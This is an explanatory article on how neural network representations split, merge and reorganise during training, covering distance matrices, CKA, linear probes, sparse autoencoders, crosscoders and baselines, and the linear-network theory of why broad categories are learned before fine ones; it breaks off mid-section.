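# How representations split, merge and reorganise while a neural network trains, and how to test explanations of it

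## What does it mean for representations to split, merge or reorganise?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, which is the network's internal representation of the input at that layer. Training changes these representations. They split when two inputs that had almost identical representations early in training later have clearly different ones, and they merge when two inputs that had different representations end up with nearly the same one. They reorganise when the whole arrangement changes in a way that goes beyond single splits and merges. Memory researchers say "differentiate" for split and "integrate" for merge.

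The question goes back to connectionist psychology, which models thinking as activity flowing among simple neuron-like units, and in particular to the work that Rogers and McClelland (2008) summarised in *Précis of Semantic Cognition*. Infants grasp broad categories first and finer ones only later, as Rogers and McClelland describe in *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition*, and their simulations addressed this fact.

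### What happens inside a network during training

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses a small model that has all the parts that matter here. In one example, the inputs are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the model's task is to output their properties: both animals can move, the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The model multiplies an input vector $x$ by a grid of numbers $W_1$ to get the hidden layer, $h = W_1x$, then multiplies $h$ by a second grid $W_2$ to get a predicted output, $\hat{y} = W_2h$. The entries of the two grids are called weights, and those of $h$ are called activations, with one for each unit (or neuron) in the layer. Most practical networks also apply a nonlinear function to each activation, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers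 with zero.

Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are, here by the squared error $\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2$ between the correct output, or target, $y$ and the network's output $\hat{y}$. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and can later run the same inputs through each copy.

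The loss in this procedure depends only on the output and has no term for how the hidden layer is arranged. The changes in $h$ need explaining because they are a by-product of weights changing to correct the outputs.

### A table of distances

The representational distance between two inputs is the distance between their activation vectors in the same layer at the same moment of training:

$$d(A,B) = \lVert h_A - h_B\rVert .$$

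Suppose a network has to output "bird" for a robin and a canary, "tree" for an oak and "flower" for a rose. Its hidden layer has two units, so each representation is a point on a plane. At an early checkpoint, the robin is at (0, 0), the canary at (0, 3), the oak at (4, 0) and the rose at (4, 0.1). By a later checkpoint, the canary has moved to (0, 0.1) and the rose to (4, 3), while the robin and the oak have not moved.

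| Pair | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| robin and canary | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| oak and rose | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| robin and oak | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| robin and rose | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| canary and oak | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| canary and rose | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The robin and the canary have merged, and the oak and the rose have split. Two other distances shifted by about 1, but those pairs were far apart before and are far apart after, so neither word fits them. The average of all six distances is 3.5 at both checkpoints, and a researcher who tracked only the average would conclude that nothing had happened. "Nearly the same" is also relative. A gap of 0.1 is small beside a gap of 4 and would be unremarkable in a layer where every gap was about 0.1. (Other measures of similarity exist, each with its own faults.)

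Mergers matter because later layers receive only the representation of an input. If two inputs have exactly the same vector in a layer, everything computed from that layer is the same for both. After a near-merger, large weights in later layers could still turn a gap of 0.1 between the vectors into a difference in the output.

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network to report whether a string of zeros and ones held an even or an odd number of ones. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates the same hidden layer after each. Once two strings produce the same hidden vector, adding the same symbols to both keeps their vectors the same, so van Rossem and Saxe counted them as one state. The number of states was small at first, then grew into a branching tree that fitted the training strings. Around the time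 the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, until a finite set remained that could handle any string. A network trained only on short strings then gave correct answers on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. Each step merged particular states, but the overall change is a good example of reorganisation, because it turned a tree of separate cases into a general procedure.

### Inputs, features and units

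The table is about individual inputs. Researchers also talk about features splitting and units merging, and these uses are easy to confuse.

A feature is a direction in a layer's activation space that responds to some property of the input. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues with popularising the claim that networks represent features as directions, and adds that the notion of a feature is far from simple. A feature need not correspond to a unit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with five feature directions that share a two-dimensional space, with some overlap between them. Two features merge when their directions become nearly the same, and one feature splits when its direction is replaced by two distinct ones.

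"Feature splitting" has another meaning that can be confused with splitting during training. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses the phrase for a feature that divides into several as the dictionary gets bigger. This kind of splitting results from changing the autoencoder, while the activations under study stay the same.

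At the third level are the units. Each hidden unit has a weight vector, the list of weights that connects it to its inputs, and two units merge when their weight vectors come to point the same way. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) describes how units in one layer gather into such groups during training, a process known as condensation. For ReLU units the merger is exact. If the second unit's incoming weights (its constant offset included) are $c$ times the first's, with $c$ positive, then their joint contribution to the output is

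$$a_1\max(0,z) + a_2\max(0,cz) = (a_1 + c\,a_2)\max(0,z),$$

where $z$ is the first unit's total input and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two outgoing weights. One unit could do the work of both.

Two units can merge without the representations of two inputs merging, and vice versa. Suppose a layer has two ReLU units with weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and receives the inputs P = (1, 0, 0) and Q = (0, 1, 0). The hidden vectors are (1, 0) for P and (0, 1) for Q, about 1.4 apart. If training changes the second unit's weights to (1, 0, 0), the units have merged, but P now gives (1, 1) and Q gives (0, 0), which are still about 1.4 apart. If training instead changes the two weight vectors to (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the weight vectors are still at right angles, but P and Q both give (1, 0), so their representations have merged. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Weight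 Decay and Neuron Condensation*, noting that concentration among the representations of samples does not establish that individual units have aligned.

A more drastic change is to rotate the whole plane in the robin example by 45 degrees and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. The units' weight vectors and all the feature directions change, but the six distances and the output stay the same. In symbols, we replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, and $Q^{-1}$ and $Q$ cancel. If $Q$ also stretches the space, the distances change too, but the output still stays the same.

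In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out how much the hidden representations of a two-layer linear network can vary while the network still solves its task. For a task that linked items to positions in a hierarchy, they chose optimal weights that arranged the hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved the task. Among solutions with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, however, the training data determine every pairwise similarity, so the representations can differ only by rotations and reflections. In general, though, the distances between representations can change without any change in the network's behaviour.

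Something similar may happen to features in language models. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and followed about 50 long-lasting features in each model. By step 1,000 of 143,000, these features were already active on much the same text as at the end of training, but their directions were still almost unrelated to their final directions. The method may explain part of this contrast. Stecher and colleagues matched features between checkpoints by how well their activity correlated and rejected any match below 0.5, so a feature had to keep a similar pattern of activity to count as lasting, but it did not have to keep a similar direction.

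### Rich and lazy training

How much hidden representations change during training depends heavily on the initial weight scale, meaning the size of the random weights before training. In the rich regime, the data reshape the hidden representations. In the lazy regime, the representations stay close to their random starting point, and the network fits the data through weight changes that are small relative to the initial weights.

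A network with two weights shows why the scale of the initial weights matters. Its output is $w_2w_1x$, and suppose training has to raise the product $w_2w_1$ by 1. If both weights start at 10, the product must go from 100 to 101, and raising each weight to 10.05, a change of half a percent, is enough. If both start at 0.1, the product must go from 0.01 to 1.01, and each weight has to grow about tenfold. The hidden activity, $w_1x$, therefore stays almost the same when the weights start large, but is mostly learned during training when they start small.

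Theorists often define the regimes through the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a gradient step on one input changes the output for another. The kernel barely changes in the lazy regime, but in the rich regime, as *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) describes it, the kernel changes throughout training and the weights move past saddles, points where the gradient is zero but moving in some direction would still lower the loss.

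In *When Representations Align*, van Rossem and Saxe (2024) showed that the size of a network's initial weights can affect whether representations merge. They used the XOR task, in which each input has two binary features and the target is 1 if the features differ and 0 if they agree. The four possible inputs therefore form two pairs, and the inputs within each pair have the same target. In a 20-layer network, the representations within each pair merged when the initial weights were small but not when they were large.

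*Get rich quick* (2024) reports that even when the initial weights are small overall, a difference in size between the first and second layers' weights can switch a network between the lazy and rich regimes. A network that starts in the lazy regime can also leave it during training. Xu and colleagues gave a network of 200 ReLU units large initial weights and added weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. The training error reached its minimum at epoch 447 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the units' directions were still widely scattered. By epoch 80,000 the directions had gathered into tight groups.

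"Rich" describes how much training transforms the features, not whether the new features are useful. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) separates the two and includes an image-classification task on which the transformation made performance worse.

### From a description to a mechanism

"The robin and the canary merged between the two checkpoints" is a description. A curve of the distance between them over training, or an equation fitted to that curve, only describes the merger in more detail. A mechanism requires more. Under the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), it must have parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they bring about the phenomenon. It is not enough for two things to be correlated, for one event to follow another, or for one to predict the other. In an example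 from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it. Similarly, a drop in the loss that regularly comes just before a merger could predict the merger without explaining it.

The encyclopedia also distinguishes asking how something works from asking how it came about, and a theory of splitting and merging has to answer the second question. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that most research on the insides of networks asks only the first. They give the example of units that respond to a single class of image. These looked like promising building blocks for understanding a network until other researchers found that they harmed its performance, and later work traced them to a leftover from early training. Studying only the finished network would not have revealed that origin.

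A mechanistic account of a merger therefore has to name a cause, state the conditions under which it acts, and predict what happens when someone removes it. On one common view of causation, saying that one thing causes another means that one could change the second by intervening on the first. The prediction is the most important requirement because it tests this claim and can fail. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes this falsifiability part of its definition of a mechanistic explanation.

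The work on XOR is a test case. Van Rossem and Saxe proposed that representations merge because their inputs share a target, provided that the initial weights are small and the network is flexible enough to behave like an arbitrary smooth function. If the targets differ, the two representations should stay apart, by an amount that grows with that difference. In experiments with only two inputs, van Rossem and Saxe fitted the theory's unknown constants at one choice of inputs and targets, then used them to predict the final distance for other choices, which is a much stronger test than fitting a curve. The conditions also mattered. When they cut the XOR network to two layers, only one of the two pairs merged, which the theory had not predicted.

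The comparison between small and large initial weights is weaker evidence about why the pairs stayed apart. Changing the scale of the weights also changes how far apart the representations start and whether the loss plateaus before it falls, so the comparison alone cannot show which of these differences was the cause.

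## How is the change measured, and when does the measuring tool create it?

The most direct measurement is the table of distances in the robin example, which researchers call a distance matrix. Rotating all the representations or shifting them by the same vector leaves every distance unchanged, but enlarging them increases the distances. If every activation at the early checkpoint becomes 30 times larger and nothing else changes, the distance between the oak and the rose rises from 0.1 to 3.0, the value that counted as a split in the earlier table. But the robin and the oak are now 120 apart, so the oak and the rose are as close as before relative to the layer's other distances.

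The usual remedy is to divide every entry by the average distance at that checkpoint. The scaled distance between the oak and the rose is then 0.03 both before and after the growth, and 0.86 after the real split. But the division can also create errors. If only the rose moves, from (4, 0.1) to (40, 0.1), the average distance rises from 3.5 to 21.4, and the scaled distance between the robin and the canary drops from 0.86 to 0.14. This looks like a merger, although neither representation moved. It is therefore safer to report both raw and scaled distances, and to believe a split only if both rise, or a merger only if both fall.

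### One number for a whole layer

Ten thousand inputs make about 50 million pairs, so researchers often compress the comparison into a single score. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. Let $X$ hold the activations at one checkpoint, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ hold those at another checkpoint for the same inputs. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

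$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. The numerator equals the sum of products, entry by entry, of two tables of dot products between inputs, one table for each checkpoint. CKA is thus a comparison of two similarity tables.

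Rotation and uniform scaling leave the score unchanged, so the thirtyfold growth above gives exactly 1 and isn't falsely counted as a change. Kornblith and colleagues argued that a score should not also ignore every invertible stretch of the space, even though the next layer could undo one. They proved that a score ignoring all such stretches gives the same value for any representation with at least as many units as inputs, provided the inputs' vectors are linearly independent.

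For the early and later checkpoints of the robin example, the numerator is 326.5 and each factor in the denominator is 19.16, so CKA is 0.89. The score stayed close to 1 even though one pair merged and another split, because the gap between animals and plants dominates both similarity tables and hardly changed. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case with two clusters in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*. Shuffling the points within one cluster destroys its internal arrangement, yet CKA approaches 1 as the distance between the clusters grows. This is a problem for anyone studying how fine distinctions appear inside broad categories.

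CKA can also collapse when almost nothing has happened. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when a single representation $\hat{x}$ out of $n$ moves ever further away while the others stay put:

$$\mathrm{CKA} \to \frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\text{mean of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{d},$$

where $d$ is the effective number of dimensions that the representations occupy. With 10,000 inputs, 50 effective dimensions and an input of typical length, the limit is 0.0007. The network's output need not change at all, because the next layer's weights may be at right angles to the direction of the move. Soares and colleagues tested the effect on 10,000 representations from an image model. They displaced 2% of them by increasing amounts, and CKA fell almost to zero.

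They propose measures based on rankings instead. The triplet index is the fraction of cases in which "A is closer to B than to C" has the same answer in both representations. Unrelated representations score about 0.5, whatever the number of inputs or units. CKA has no such fixed floor: for independent random points, its score covered nearly the whole range as Soares and colleagues varied the sample size and the dimension. (In very many dimensions, random points are all about equally far apart, so any two clouds of them have similar tables.)

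Rankings can also miss merges and splits. In the robin example, 10 of the 12 triplet comparisons agree, a score of 0.83, and the two disagreements concern neither the pair that merged nor the pair that split. The robin was already the canary's nearest neighbour, and moving closer did not change that. The quadruplet index, which tests whether A is closer to B than C is to D, does better here. Only one of its three comparisons agrees, because the robin and the canary used to be further apart than the oak and the rose and are now closer together.

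Sampling can also distort the measurement. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows that CKA has no unbiased estimator, meaning that no formula applied to a limited sample gets the right answer on average. A related distance does have one. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), a popular CKA estimator can give arbitrarily low scores to perfectly aligned representations when researchers sample both inputs and neurons, and the bias grows with the dimensionality of the representation. If training changes the dimensionality, this bias alone could bend a curve of CKA over checkpoints. Recording every unit in the layer removes one source of the bias, but the inputs are still a sample. CKA has no obvious replacement, since *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a set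 of tests in which no measure consistently beat the others.

Even a perfectly estimated score gives most weight to whatever varies most. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned two classification tasks, one depending on an easy linear feature and the other on a hard nonlinear one, and performed both perfectly on new inputs. In its last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. Its distance matrix was very similar to those of networks trained only on the easy task and very different from those of networks trained only on the hard one. A network could therefore presumably learn a difficult distinction late in training while such measures barely changed.

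### What a linear probe establishes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's representations without changing the network. It classifies a representation $h$ as positive when $w\cdot h + b > 0$. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples, then score the probe by its accuracy on new examples. High accuracy means that a weighted sum can extract the labelled information from that layer.

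A probe's accuracy does not establish that a split has occurred. At the early checkpoint the oak is at (4, 0) and the rose at (4, 0.1), and a probe with $w = (0, 1)$ and $b = -0.05$ separates them perfectly. The distance then grows thirtyfold, but the accuracy stays at 100%. If each plant instead appeared in many pictures, whose representations scattered around these points with a standard deviation of 1, the best probe would be right about 52% of the time early on and 93% later. Accuracy depends on the gap relative to the scatter, so it can also rise when the scatter shrinks and the two centres don't move.

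Probes also tend to overstate how much a network has learned about simple features. In the experiment with the easy and the hard feature, from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a probe could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, because the random layers preserved enough of the input for a weighted sum to recover it. Someone who probed only the trained network might have concluded that training created the distinction.

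A network can also contain information before it uses it. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that probes on a language model's hidden states could detect whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's output favoured the matching verb. The probe therefore gives an earlier date for the change than behaviour does, and neither date is wrong. A probe tests only the first part of Lampinen and colleagues' stricter standard, under which a pattern of activity represents something only if researchers can reliably decode it and changing the pattern changes behaviour as expected.

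### Matching features from separate autoencoders

Distances and probes require the researcher to choose the inputs or the labels in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead produces its own list of features. From an activation vector $h$ it computes a code $z$ and then a reconstruction $\hat{h}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry corresponds to one feature, and the column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ with the same index is that feature's direction. To follow features through training, researchers can fit one autoencoder at each checkpoint and then match features between checkpoints. Matching is necessary because the order of the features is arbitrary. A common choice is the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, usually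 measured by the cosine of the angle between directions.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the lists of features agree even when the network is the same. They fitted two autoencoders with 32,768 features each to one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both paired it with the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were shared between autoencoders with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Agreement was lower for autoencoders with more features and higher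 for those trained longer.

Suppose a network does not change between two checkpoints, and a researcher fits an autoencoder to each with a new seed. At the Pythia rate, 58% of the features would seem to have disappeared, and an equal number of new ones would seem to have appeared.

Agreement between runs varies with the setup. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. They used a smaller dictionary, another model and a looser matching rule, so their figure does not contradict the 42%. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. Removing these unstable features had little effect on the network's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as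 stable ones. The unstable features of different runs occupied much the same region of activation space, which the autoencoders had divided along different axes.

Such a choice of axes can look like a change in the network. Suppose one autoencoder finds two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a second describes the same plane with (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The direction (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.71 with both new directions, so a rule that accepts every match above 0.7 counts it as split. The direction (0.71, 0.71) matches both old ones, which looks like a merger. In three dimensions, the same rule can count births and deaths instead. The directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3 span the same space as the three axes, but no cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so the rule finds no matches.

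Giving every autoencoder the same seed doesn't solve the problem, because it can produce the opposite error. If the autoencoders' directions stay close to their shared random starting values, features will match across checkpoints regardless of how the network changed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this explains some of the good matches other researchers found between layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, whose published autoencoders all started from one seed.

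Matching by activity, as Stecher and colleagues did, avoids some of these problems but has others. If "salt" and "pepper" always occur together in the sample of text, two distinct features will have nearly the same activity and may be mistaken for one. A feature that starts by responding to "dog" and broadens to all pets may fall below the required correlation and be counted as dead. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, reports how well features agree in both direction and activity, because the two can behave differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also checking whether editing the two matched features has the same effect on the network's output.

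### One crosscoder for every checkpoint

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method, and Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied it to checkpoints of language models. For an input whose activation vector is $x_c$ at checkpoint $c$, the crosscoder computes one code $f$ from all the checkpoints together and then reconstructs each checkpoint with its own decoder:

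$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^{c}_{\text{enc}}x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^{c}_{\text{dec}}f + b^{c}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Feature 17 refers to the same feature at every checkpoint, although its decoder vector may change direction during training. The vector's length indicates how strongly the feature contributes. To compare two checkpoints, researchers often divide the length at the later checkpoint by the sum of the lengths at both. A value near 1 suggests that the feature appeared between the checkpoints, a value near 0 that it disappeared, and a value near 0.5 that it persisted.

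The training objective can distort these lengths because it adds to the reconstruction error a penalty on each feature's activity multiplied by the lengths of its decoder vectors. Suppose a single feature has activity 1 and its true strength at some checkpoint is $s$. Training sets its decoder length $d$ to minimise $(s-d)^2 + \lambda d$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, which gives $d = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 0.2 early and 1.0 later gets lengths of 0 and 0.8. The summary is then 1, so the feature seems to have appeared between the checkpoints although it was present at both.

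*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) calls this error Complete Shrinkage. It also describes Latent Decoupling, in which a feature common to two models ends up as separate entries in the dictionary, which would look like one feature dying and another being born. The paper compares a language model with its chat version, but the equations are the same for two checkpoints. In another group's crosscoder with 16,384 features, 265 seemed exclusive to the chat model and 98 to the original. Many of the 265 showed signs of Complete Shrinkage, though some really did behave differently. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active very often and to respond to several unrelated things, so an apparent birth that nobody can interpret is suspect.

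Splits are even harder to measure, because a crosscoder can represent the same split in two ways. Suppose a network represents robins and canaries identically at first and differently later. The crosscoder could use a "robin" feature and a "canary" feature throughout, with decoder vectors that coincide at the early checkpoint and diverge afterwards. Or it could use a "bird" feature that vanishes and two new features that replace it. Both versions reconstruct the activations equally well and have the same penalty, so the training objective is the same for both. Counting features would show no change in the first version, and one death and two births in the second. Mergers create the same ambiguity in reverse. The angle between decoder vectors at the same checkpoint is more informative than the count, if the researcher also checks which features are active there.

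He et al. addressed several measurement problems in a crosscoder that tracks the output weights of language models over 32 checkpoints. They centred and rescaled the weights at each checkpoint so that general growth could not be mistaken for the growth of a feature. Their penalty levels off for large contributions instead of shrinking them steadily. They also compared only the shape of each feature's trajectory, because multiplying a feature's code by any factor and dividing all its decoder vectors by the same factor leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A feature still counts as active only above a threshold, so a weak early contribution can go unrecorded.

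Very early checkpoints pose a separate difficulty because autoencoders can struggle to reconstruct activations from random networks. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced a model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the loss mostly rose by less than 0.2, even at the earlier checkpoints they used. This suggests that the crosscoder fit the activations well, but good reconstruction is weaker evidence than it may seem.

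### Plausible features where nothing was learned

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted autoencoders to Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and to versions with random weights. For a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation of what made the feature active, then tried to use it to recognise where the feature was active. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

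The random networks' features were simpler, mostly responding to one or a few particular words or word fragments. They also did not become more abstract in later layers, whereas the trained networks' features did. Because of these differences, Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing real. But a feature with a convincing explanation at an early checkpoint is poor evidence that the network has learned anything yet.

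Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They froze parts of it at random values, or let its feature directions move only slightly from a random start, and compared the results with normal autoencoders on activations from real language models. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits of the model's behaviour. In a separate test with 3,200 known artificial features of varying frequency, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, which suggests that a false birth may also occur when an existing feature becomes common or strong enough for the autoencoder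 to detect.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders fitted to small amounts of data matched one fitted to far more data on several quality scores, but autoencoders with similar scores did not necessarily learn the same features.

### Baselines for a claimed split or merge

The simplest baseline is the untrained network. Researchers should apply the same inputs and the same probe or autoencoder to the step-0 checkpoint, and the claimed change should exceed whatever they find there. But trained weights are often larger than initial ones, so this comparison can't separate the effects of learning from those of larger weights. Heap and colleagues therefore also replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, which removes what the network learned but keeps the size of its weights.

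Shuffling the labels tests whether the grouping matters. When He and colleagues fitted probes to shuffled labels, accuracy in their main tasks stayed below 0.56, where chance was 0.5. Distances can be tested in the same way. To check a claim that inputs with the same target merged, one can reassign the targets at random and count how often pairs that now share a target seem to have merged as much. In the robin example, only one of the six pairs shares a target, so a random relabelling would pick out the merged pair one time in six, and four inputs are therefore too few to support the claim.

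Random features used for comparison need to resemble the real ones. In Pythia-160M's 768-dimensional activation space, the best match for a given direction among 32,768 random directions has a cosine of about 0.16. A cosine of 0.3 is well above that but still far from showing that two features are the same. When He and colleagues tested whether certain features carried a task, they compared them with random features that had similar decoder lengths, were active about as often and pushed the answer in the same direction. Without this matching, a feature might stand out only because it is strong or frequent.

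The last baseline is to refit the tool to the same checkpoint. If two autoencoders share 42% of their features on one checkpoint and 35% across two checkpoints, training can account for at most 7 points of the mismatch. The mismatch alone does not show which features changed. A claim about a particular feature is stronger if that feature reappears in nearly every refit at one checkpoint and in almost none at the other. For unstable features, the findings of Gerasimov and colleagues suggest comparing the whole region the features span. Refitting takes a lot of compute, since even ten refits at each of 32 checkpoints would mean training 320 autoencoders for a single layer. A crosscoder needs refitting too, because its features also depend on a random start.

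## Why do networks separate broad categories before fine ones?

In a small enough network, theorists can calculate representational distances in advance instead of measuring them at checkpoints. Saxe and colleagues did this for the two-layer linear network described earlier, with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$. In their solution, the network learns a distinction faster when it is stronger in the training data. Broad distinctions are usually the strongest, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates a canary from a salmon.

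### From weight equations to learning times

Each training example changes the weights slightly. If the steps are small, the network sees many examples before its weights change much, so only averages over the data matter. Let $\Sigma^x$ hold the correlations among the inputs and $\Sigma^{yx}$ those between outputs and inputs. The weights then follow two equations:

$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^{\top}\left(\Sigma^{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma^{x}\right), \qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma^{yx} - W_2W_1\Sigma^{x}\right)W_1^{\top}.$$

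The time constant $\tau$ is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The bracketed term is the part of the input-output correlations that the network does not yet reproduce. Each layer changes in proportion to this error multiplied by the other layer's weights, so if both layers' weights start small, both layers learn slowly at first.

Suppose now that the inputs are uncorrelated, so that $\Sigma^x$ is the identity matrix. This is the case when each item has its own input unit. The singular value decomposition splits the input-output correlations into separate terms:

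$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^{\alpha}v^{\alpha\top}.$$

Each term is a mode. The vector $v^\alpha$ gives every item a position on some dimension, such as animal versus plant, and $u^\alpha$ gives how strongly each property is associated with that dimension. The singular value $s_\alpha$ is the mode's strength in the data.

If the small initial weights already line up with these modes, both layers carry a given mode with the same strength, $c$. Either weight equation then reduces to $\tau\,dc/dt = c(s - c^2)$. The strength of the mode in the whole network is $a = c^2$, which gives

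$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a).$$

No other mode appears in this equation, so each mode grows independently. From a starting strength $\epsilon$, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/\epsilon}.$$

While $a$ is small, it grows like $e^{2st/\tau}$. Because $s$ is in the exponent, a mode that is only somewhat stronger in the data soon has a large lead. A mode comes within $\epsilon$ of its final strength $s$ after a time of about

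$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}.$$

The hidden representation of item $i$ has the coordinate $h_i^\alpha = \sqrt{a_\alpha(t)}\,v_i^\alpha$ along mode $\alpha$. This holds up to a rotation of the whole layer, which leaves distances unchanged. The squared distance between two items is therefore

$$\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 = \sum_\alpha a_\alpha(t)\,(v_i^\alpha - v_j^\alpha)^2 .$$

Two items split when a mode on which they have different positions grows.

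### Four items and seven properties

In the earlier example of the canary, the salmon, the oak and the rose, the animals can move and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. Suppose that all four also grow and that the plants have roots. Each item thus has three properties, two of which it shares with the other member of its category and one with each item in the other category. These counts determine the singular values, whose squares are $3+2+1+1=7$, $3+2-1-1=3$ and, twice, $3-2=1$. (The correlations here are sums over the four items. Taking averages instead would only stretch the time axis.)

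| Mode | Singular value | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Learning time for $\epsilon = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all items | 2.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0$\tau$ |
| animal or plant | 1.73 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 4.3$\tau$ |
| canary or salmon | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 6.9$\tau$ |
| oak or rose | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 6.9$\tau$ |

The canary and the salmon differ only on the third mode, so their squared distance is $2a_3$. The squared distance between the canary and the oak is $a_2 + a_3$, because the third and fourth modes grow equally fast.

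| Time | Canary to salmon, squared | Canary to oak, squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1.5$\tau$ | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 2.5$\tau$ | 0.26 | 1.46 |
| 4$\tau$ | 1.50 | 2.48 |
| 6$\tau$ | 1.99 | 2.73 |

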